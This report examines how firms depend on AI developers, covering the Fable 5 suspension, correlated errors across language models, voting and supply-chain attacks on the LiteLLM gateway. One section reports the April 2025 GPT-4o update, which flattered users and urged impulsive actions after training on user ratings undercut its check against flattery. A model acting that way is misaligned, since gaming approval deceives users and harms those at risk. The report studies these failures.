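The post concludes that the Chinese developer Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table is weak evidence for that. Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, in the week after the suspension, so it would probably have gained users anyway. MiniMax, which the order did not affect, lost 4.3 points between the second week and the fourth, more than the 3.1 Anthropic lost. The table's zeros for Z.ai also look wrong, because an older GLM model had nearly 2% of traffic before the launch, according to the post's daily figures.

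Total traffic also grew during the month, so Anthropic's models handled more tokens than before even with a smaller share. They handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 appeared, 5.95 trillion in the launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Anthropic therefore kept most of the launch week's gain without the new model.

Payment records don't show businesses leaving Anthropic in large numbers either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share was almost flat at 39.5%. Anthropic's share reached 43.5% in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Revenue better reflects how heavily customers used Anthropic's models, and Hammond's (2026) *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* reports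 that the suspension was the main reason the company's growth suffered in June. Its annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

FutureSearch said the effect was small because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing coding product, ran on models that the order did not cover. Even so, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

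### If customers had relied on the model for a year

Fable 5 was three days old when it was withdrawn. *Total Recall*, advice to companies from the research firm Forrester, argues that there was little harm because most firms had not yet built the model into anything important, and that the next suspension may come later in a model's life. After a year, a firm would have written its instructions to suit one model and tested its products against that model's behaviour. Another model would respond differently, so the firm would have to test everything again before relying on it. Forrester adds that a firm may also depend on a model through software bought from others, and needs to know whether those vendors have tested a replacement.

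The US Department of Defense's move away from Claude gives a rough idea of how long a large customer needs to switch models. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over their military use. In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026), and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". After more than three months, up to a third of those workflows may still have used Claude. The department's security rules probably make it slower than an ordinary company, but a company that lost its model overnight would not have three months to switch.

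Customers may not come to depend on a model even after it has been on sale for a year, though. Hammond reports that in late August Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools, because it was expensive and older models could handle most of the work. An order against the models that ran Claude Code would have done far more damage than the one against Fable 5.

The damage would also depend on how many customers had to move at once. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August after growing 35% since the start of July, so it was about $30 billion at the end of June. Anthropic's was already $47 billion in May. If an order had shut down all of Anthropic's models and its customers had all turned to OpenAI, demand there would have more than doubled overnight. OpenAI probably could not have served them, because computing capacity was scarce. Anthropic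 describes the competition for it as intense in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Customers could replace Fable 5 easily in June partly because they had little work to move.

### How ordinary outages compare

Fable 5 had several ordinary failures soon after its return. On 16 July, a fault at the company supplying the model caused errors for Copilot users for four and a half hours. An average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 30.85%, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). The next day, a fault on Anthropic's side hid the model from some users and wrongly demanded extra payment. At the peak, over 400 people reported the problem on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, according to Banerjee's *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) records that another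 fault at the supplier made the model unavailable in Copilot for about an hour on 30 July.

If requests arrived evenly, Copilot users lost as much service in the 16 July outage as they would have in a complete shutdown of about four minutes. The June suspension lasted more than 18 days. GitHub noted that users could avoid the July errors by choosing another model, but with 1.4% of requests failing, most had little reason to do more than try again. Rival developers would have needed hardly any spare capacity to serve those who did switch.

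A withdrawal also calls for different decisions from an outage. Customers usually expect an outage to end within hours, so waiting is sensible. In June they didn't know whether to wait or rebuild. On 18 June FutureSearch forecast that the model would most likely return around 22 July, with an 80% chance of a return between late June and the end of January 2027. A firm that expected it back in July would have made do with Opus 4.8, while one that expected it in January would have started moving its products to another developer.

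### Carney's comparison with 2008

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the suspension showed the danger of "over-reliance on certain models". Carney, who had run the central banks of Canada and England, drew a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis. Erkul Dayanc (2026) quotes him as saying "we have similar things in terms of model risk" and calling for "redundancy and diversity" in AI. Carney did not blame anyone for the suspension, but said it would be a mistake not to learn from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* also quotes him as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option."

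Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, took the parallel to be with the links between banks. That parallel does not fit well. In 2008 banks owed each other money, so the failure of one weakened the others. In June one firm's loss of Fable 5 did not cause another's, except where a company resold the model inside its own product and so passed the loss down the supply chain to its customers. Cutting links between customers would not have preserved anyone's access, because all of them depended on the same decision in Washington.

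The withdrawal more closely resembles another feature of 2008. Many banks held similar mortgage investments, so a fall in house prices hurt them all at once, even those that had not lent to each other. Fable 5's customers were likewise all exposed to one model and to the government that could withdraw it.

Redundancy, such as buying Fable 5 from both Amazon and Google, was useless on 12 June. Diversity would have helped, because a firm that had already tested its product on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could have kept working.

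### Several developers under one government

Using two American developers is less safe than it looks, because the US government can restrict both at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the month the government suspended Fable 5, it also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Ordinary customers could not get either company's newest model until July. Both companies kept selling their older models, so for a firm that had just lost Fable 5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was a better backup than GPT-5.6.

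In defending Fable 5, Anthropic argued that other developers' models could do what had alarmed the government, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If that is right, the order covered one company only because the government chose not to apply its reasoning consistently. A more consistent government might have restricted several developers at once.

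Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of failing for reasons of its own, and each government has a 1% chance per year of withdrawing all its country's models.

- A firm with one American developer has a 1.99% chance of losing its model in a given year.
- With two American developers, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 1.01%. Adding more cannot bring it below 1%, because the government can still withdraw them all.
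- With one American developer and one from another country, the chance is about 0.04%, provided that the two governments act independently.

In this example the correlation between two American developers is about 0.5, so American developers, however many there were, would spread risk no better than two independent developers. The 1% figures are illustrative, and governments may not act independently either, since one country's restrictions could prompt another's.

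Forrester calls the urge to move to a foreign provider "understandable and wrong", because a European or Chinese model is exposed to intervention by its own government, and a Chinese one raises worries about state access to data. This is a good argument against replacing an American model with a foreign one, since a company would still depend on one government. It is less persuasive against adding a foreign model as a backup, which Forrester itself advises companies to consider.

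The order also hurt people to whom the US government is not accountable. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected British as well as American customers and had raised the question of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. Narayan pointed to the British government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Chips would let British firms run models in Britain, but the firms would still need models that the owners could not switch off.

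### What open-weight models add

Open-weight models come closest to meeting that need, because a developer cannot recall files that customers have already downloaded. Examples include GLM-5.2 and M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that several other companies also host. After the suspension, Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos to Work on the Frontier* recommended M3, noting that firms can run it on their own computers and so avoid relying on anyone's service. Kilo sells access to M3 and so had an interest in recommending it, but its point about control is correct.

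Controlling a model's files still leaves some risks. A government can forbid companies to host or use the copies, even though it cannot delete them, and hosts in the United States would have to obey an American order. A hosted copy also has the model's flaws.

Open-weight models are not always an adequate replacement either. *Quantitative Analysis* collected mixed opinions of GLM-5.2 from programmers. Some finished small projects with it and noticed no problems, while others complained that it went round in circles and doubted itself. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, but it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, which offsets part of the saving.

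Few American firms had such a backup. Ramp estimates that in June 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms that offer open-weight models. This is an imperfect measure because those platforms offer other models too. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were mostly adding a supplier rather than replacing one. In a longer suspension covering more models, most of the businesses not using these platforms would have had to choose, test and set up an alternative at the same time as everyone else.

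## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A firm that lost access to Fable 5 in June needed only a second model that was still on sale. Protecting against mistakes is harder, because two models can make the same one. If both misread a contract clause in the same way, a firm that compares their answers will see agreement and carry on. The value of a second developer's model as a check therefore depends on how often it fails on the same tasks as the first. Software engineers faced this problem forty years ago with programs written by people.

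### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. If their failures are not independent, the gain may be far smaller.

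Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version went through a million tests. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem they had tested. Some advocates of multiversion programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*,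 Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, pointed to causes such as similar designs and shared misreadings of an ambiguous specification. But programs can fail together even when their programmers make unrelated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an explanation proposed by the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025%. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as often.

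Ghanem notes that engineering standards judge whether a checker is independent by its technical, managerial and financial separation from the builder. Two vendors can pass that test and still use the same foundation model, or models that learned from the same public text. Separate contracts are therefore weak evidence that the vendors' products fail on different inputs.

### Agreement on wrong answers

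In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar AI models' mistakes are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a ranking run at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions.

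Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, whose questions have three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than chance.

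Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people choose those too. But the 60% figure still matters to a firm that runs two models and sends only their disagreements to a person. On questions like HELM's, that person would never see 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong.

Some pairs agreed on wrong answers much more often than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. To find out which features of a pair make its errors more alike, they ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The table gives the estimated increase in agreement, in percentage points.

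| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 | 8.6 |

The résumé column is less reliable than the others. It measures whether two models departed from human ratings in the same direction, and Kim and colleagues hand-labelled only 450 of the pairings. If their ratings were unusual, all the models would depart from them in the same direction.

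On HELM, the similarity of two models' errors depended about six times as much on their accuracy as on whether they had the same developer. Because more accurate models make more similar errors, a firm that picks the best model from each of two companies gets a pair with unusually similar errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found little benefit from changing developer. Among 15 recent models, errors on a mixture of tests had an average correlation of 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

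In 2025, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a more refined measure. The measure adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance given their accuracy, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option as well as the option it chooses. In the same study, a model acting as a judge favoured models that resembled it, which makes the common practice of using one model to check another less reliable. Kim and colleagues saw this effect directly when they used one HELM model to grade the others. It marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

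### How often every model is wrong

Systemic risk depends on how often all the models in a market fail at once, which agreement between pairs does not measure. Chen measured this co-failure rate for 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and they all got the same 17 wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. If the models' errors were independent, there would almost never be a problem that all 67 got wrong.

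Chen then used a four-step method called a Gaussian copula to calculate the co-failure rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models.

1. Give each model a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and count the model as wrong when its score falls below a threshold. Set the threshold to match the model's real error rate. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, it is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean.
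2. For each pair of models, find how strongly their hidden scores must be correlated for the two to be wrong together as often as they really were. The average across pairs was 0.78.
3. Combine the models. In the simplest version, each model's score is √r·U + √(1 − r)·ξ, where r is the average correlation, U is a number shared by all the models that represents how easy the problem is, and ξ is a separate random number for each model.
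4. Calculate how often all 67 scores fall below their thresholds at once.

The result was 2.1%, or about 7 problems instead of 17. Chen repeated the calculation using each pair's own correlation instead of the average, simulating 400,000 problems, and got 2.3%.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chen's analysis treated the plain correlation between right and wrong marks, which averaged 0.53, as the correlation between hidden scores. This gave a predicted rate of 0.16%, so the actual rate looked 32 times as high as predicted instead of 2.5 times.

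Correlations between pairs of models understate joint failure because they do not determine how often larger groups fail together. Chen proves this with a three-model example, which works out as follows for four questions.

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both groups each model is wrong on two questions out of four, and each pair is wrong together on one, which is what independent errors would produce. But in group 1 at least one model is right on every question, while in group 2 all three fail on a quarter of the questions. The variance formula for the 1,000 firms uses only the correlation between pairs, so it gives the right spread for either group but not the chance that everything fails at once.

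Chen thinks the real models resemble group 2, in that there is a small set of problems that all of them get wrong. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of problems and each independently gets 20% of the rest wrong. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of problems, three on 5.8%, and any larger number on at least 5%. The copula's prediction instead keeps falling towards zero as models are added, because it assumes every extra model has some chance of succeeding. Chen's data fit this account. The copula was accurate for pairs, as it must be, and its underestimate grew steadily as Chen enlarged the group to 67. A firm with two suppliers can therefore rely on the correlation between them, while a regulator worried about all suppliers failing together should measure joint failure directly.

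Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) found in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that a Gaussian copula matched real models' errors well. They tested true-or-false and positive-or-negative judgements, where guessing is right half the time, so the models in a large group are unlikely to all get the same question wrong. Even under this more optimistic account, there is a limit to what voting can achieve. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.78, the best combination of infinitely many models is still wrong 17% of the time.

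### Whether faulty questions explain it

A wrong answer key would produce the pattern Chen found, because models that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong and every model would appear to have failed. Chen does not report any check of the MATH-500 keys. The copula predicted about 7 joint failures, so roughly ten bad keys among 330 would explain the other ten. Grading software that failed to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format would have the same effect, and Chen had already regraded all the results once because an earlier grading program mishandled long answers.

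Wrong answer keys also affect the finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions. These questions would account for at most a fifteenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%. They could account for half the apparent errors of a model that scores 96%, and all the other strong models would share them.

Chen's other tests help to separate these explanations.

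| Test | Models | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

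The programming test is the best evidence that wrong answer keys don't explain the shared failures. Chen kept only problems for which a known human solution passed the automatic grader, discarding 77 of the 140 collected. All 18 models still failed the same five of the remaining 63, about three times the number the copula predicted. Because five is such a small count, the 90% interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2. On MATH-500 the ratio was 2.5, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.4. These intervals account for chance in which problems were on the test, but not for mistakes in the keys.

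The two science tests used the same questions, first with answer options and then without. Removing the options raised the co-failure rate from zero, probably because when 52 models choose among a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Chen used a panel of five models to judge the free answers. There were 19 joint failures when all five judges had to accept an answer, and 3 when only one did. Since model judges also share errors, the range from 3 to 19 is a better guide than the single figure of 10.

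In a test on Colombian law, three of five such problems were faulty. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each reviewed by legal experts, and all 15 models missed the same five. One of the five depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, options that models tend to avoid. Mathematics has fewer ambiguous questions than law, so the share of faulty ones among Chen's 17 is probably smaller than three in five. Until someone checks those 17 problems by hand, 5.2% is best read as an upper estimate for Chen's group of models.

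The results also depend on which models were tested. Chen left out "thinking" models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the best model in the test solved only 83.6% of the problems. Stronger systems would probably solve some of the 17 problems.

### What voting gains

High costs and modest gains long confined N-version programming to a few safety-critical uses, but a language model can now write many versions of a program cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. The study discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

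If two programs each fail 3 out of 10 tests and their failures are independent, they should share 0.9 failures on average. Nogueira and colleagues calculated this expected overlap for each pair of programs and found that the actual overlap was significantly higher in 66% of pairs. On tests of extreme cases, such as the largest permitted input, this was true of 72% of pairs.

On average, a program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the five-program vote would have reached roughly 95%, so voting achieved 44% of that possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24%. The programming language made a small difference, and the style of instruction made almost none, even when the instruction asked for an unconventional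 solution.

A review of roughly 650 of the faulty programs showed why. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on summary figures, such as the size of a grid, instead of examining its layout. Programs that look different and fail on different tests may therefore share a weakness.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less alike than weaker models' failures, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two models fail the same tests. Weak models share simple coding errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, which strong models avoid. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, so their strongest models were not comparable with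 the leading ones in Chen's group.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment and got a more favourable result from voting. It used the original missile specification and 48 programs from five coding agents running 23 different models. According to Ghanem, many programs failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Yet voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from about 387 to 131. A few very bad programs can raise an average like this, and voting is good at overruling them. The result supports the software researcher Les Hatton's older argument that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are not independent. But adding versions cannot repair an ambiguous specification, and a firm that sends the same unclear instruction to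 two vendors should expect both to misunderstand it.

In the Colombian test, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote beat the models' average of 74.6% and all but four of the individual models, so a customer who did not know which model was best would have gained from voting. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that voting does not help. Their reason is that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Such shared errors removed well over half of the possible gain, since a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right on about 98% of questions.

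The Colombian vote also did worse because it counted weak and strong models equally. Chen found the same effect across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, where a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. When Chen combined only models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Diversity therefore helps only among models good enough to be worth consulting, and Kim and colleagues found that those models' wrong answers were the most alike.

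### From shared errors to systemic risk

None of these tests shows that many organisations will fail at the same time. A wrong answer about Colombian procedure harms one client, and the next client asks about something else on another day. Even if every model misses the same 5% of questions, losses are spread over time when customers ask different questions. Shared errors cause simultaneous failures only when many customers ask the same question at about the same time, for example after a change in tax law or surprising financial news.

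Errors in code are different, because they stay in place until someone finds them. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% contained a security vulnerability, and the nine models made broadly the same errors. Companies that bought models from different developers could therefore have similar weaknesses at the same time, which is close to the situation that worried Geer and colleagues in 2003. The danger is still smaller than with Slammer, because a single Slammer message worked on every unpatched copy of SQL Server, while an attacker would have to adapt an attack to each of these programs. Defenders can also search for the flaws automatically. In a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted.

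Models are also becoming more accurate, which limits joint failure however similar their errors are, because a group of models can't all be wrong together more often than its most accurate member is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, Chen found that a customer who always switched to the best available model was 33 points more accurate by 2026 than one who had kept the best model of 2024. If two models are each wrong on 20% of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they fail together on 10.4% of tasks. If their error rates fall to 5% while the correlation doubles to 0.8, they fail together on only 4.1%. Customers are better off, but the second model is a poorer check on the first, because it is now right in only 19% of the first model's failures, down from 48%.

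Shared errors also do little harm if the people who read the answers do not adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such adoption in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro calculates that consulting all three models is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula for the variance of an average gives 1.2.

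The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low when an event happened and too high when it did not. Part of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted. On average, each of the three models overestimated the probability of events by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

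Spiro then examined whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had moved slightly, but both were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to be reliable. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The later human forecast dates from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of the three models tested existed yet, so the result is very weak evidence of what people do with AI advice now.

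There is some evidence that less expert users absorb a model's errors. In a controlled experiment that Ghanem describes, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. When software acts on a model's answer without anyone reading it, no person can catch the error first.

Spiro's last comparison also raises doubt about whether the errors are new. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were most overconfident on largely the same subjects as the models later were, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five points are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that models learned some of their biases from human writing. People who reason from the same sources already share errors, so the relevant comparison for AI is with a world in which mistakes are partly correlated rather than independent.

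### Making models err differently

If developers could train equally accurate models that failed on different cases, customers could diversify without giving up quality. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied mathematically whether a single dataset is enough to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that, for programs that sort cases into two classes, the answer depends on where the errors come from.

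Some errors come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose good credit shows up in an unusual way, and the training data contain 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group. Every model trained on those data would then have no evidence about the group, and all of them might reject its members. Training more models on the same records would not help, but the chance of missing the group falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that some increase in the number of records is unavoidable in the worst case.

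Other errors come from chance events during training, such as the random starting point. Training several models on the same data can help with these errors if the outcome depends mainly on the random choices and hardly at all on which records are in the sample. When most random choices lead to the right answer on a case, the chance that all the models get it wrong shrinks quickly as their number grows. However, training methods that depend so little on the sample need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that splitting the data among the models is usually more practical.

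Data splitting trains each model on its own share of the records. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a particular case wrong, three models trained on separate datasets of the same size will all get it wrong 0.8% of the time, but this requires three times as much data. When the amount of data is fixed, each model is weaker because it learns from less. Even so, Cohen and colleagues argue that training two models on separate halves will often produce fewer shared failures than training one model on everything and using it twice.

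These results are theorems about simple classifiers, not experiments on foundation models. Cohen and colleagues leave training methods that directly penalise shared errors, and models built on a common pre-trained base, for future work. Rival developers also train on much of the same public text, so their data are far from separate. For now, customers who want a check with different weaknesses may do better with something other than a second model. Ghanem recommends tools such as program analysers and proof checkers, which do not learn from examples and so do not inherit a model's blind spots, although they can check only properties that someone has specified.

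Developers have little commercial reason to hold back training data to make their models differ from their rivals' models. A company that held back half its data would sell a less accurate model, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers.

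## Faults that reach every user of one model

A fault in a single model, or in software that many organisations use to reach their models, can within hours affect everyone who depends on it. An error shared by rival models usually harms customers one at a time, as each asks a question that triggers it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

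ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not say how many of them used the new version. Some will have chosen another model or not used ChatGPT that weekend, so 500 million is an upper limit.

OpenAI watched the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new problems. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

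The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called that the wrong decision.

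The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its A/B tests also use these ratings to judge a new version, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. OpenAI had several checks, but the ones it trusted most were too similar to the training to catch its errors.

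OpenAI's accounts concern ChatGPT. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can usually choose a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. This protects them from a bad update but also delays good ones.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A company whose models stay unchanged can still be exposed to faults in the software that connects it to them. LiteLLM, a free gateway library, takes requests in one format and passes them to whichever developer's model the company has chosen. This makes switching easy, so a company might well adopt it to depend less on one developer.

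Programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they and their automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week.

On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a corrupted version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws (Help Net Security, *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack*, 2026). LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy automatically when they prepared new releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, explains that the attackers got in because the system fetched Trivy without fixing its version, ran all the steps of a release in one shared computing environment, and stored the passwords for publishing LiteLLM there. The attackers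 used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's maintainers say these versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, including 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported the malware.

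PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more credible than 40 minutes. PyPI removed the malicious versions and counted over 119,000 downloads of them. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version automatically. The rest were safe because someone had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had told the installer to use a particular version.

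LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-packaged copy of the gateway, was also unaffected because it uses fixed versions of its components. But some companies that had never chosen LiteLLM may have received the malware through other programs that install LiteLLM for their own use, such as tools for building AI agents.

Downloads can't be counted as victims, because one automated system may install the library many times a day. The firmest evidence of harm comes from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) identified it as the first organisation to confirm publicly that the attack had led to a breach of its systems. Mercor called itself "one of thousands" affected, and Meta reportedly paused its work with the company, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

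Estimates of the total come from companies that sell security services. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files, of which the company matched 118,829 to 2,488 corporate domains. It could not link the other 73% to an owner, so some organisations may not know that thieves have their passwords. CloudSEK also counted close to 2,500 organisations but stressed, according to Help Net Security, that its figures reflect exposure, not confirmed breaches.

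The stolen files included keys for AI services. A company with accounts at three developers would typically give its gateway a key for each, so one infected copy of the gateway could expose all three accounts. Using several developers does not protect against this if all the traffic goes through the same gateway.

### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM's maintainers tightened their release process after March. On 21 October an attacker took control of that process and used it to build, sign and publish a malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. A customer who checked the signature would probably have found it valid. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a key to an internal tool in May and had never revoked it.

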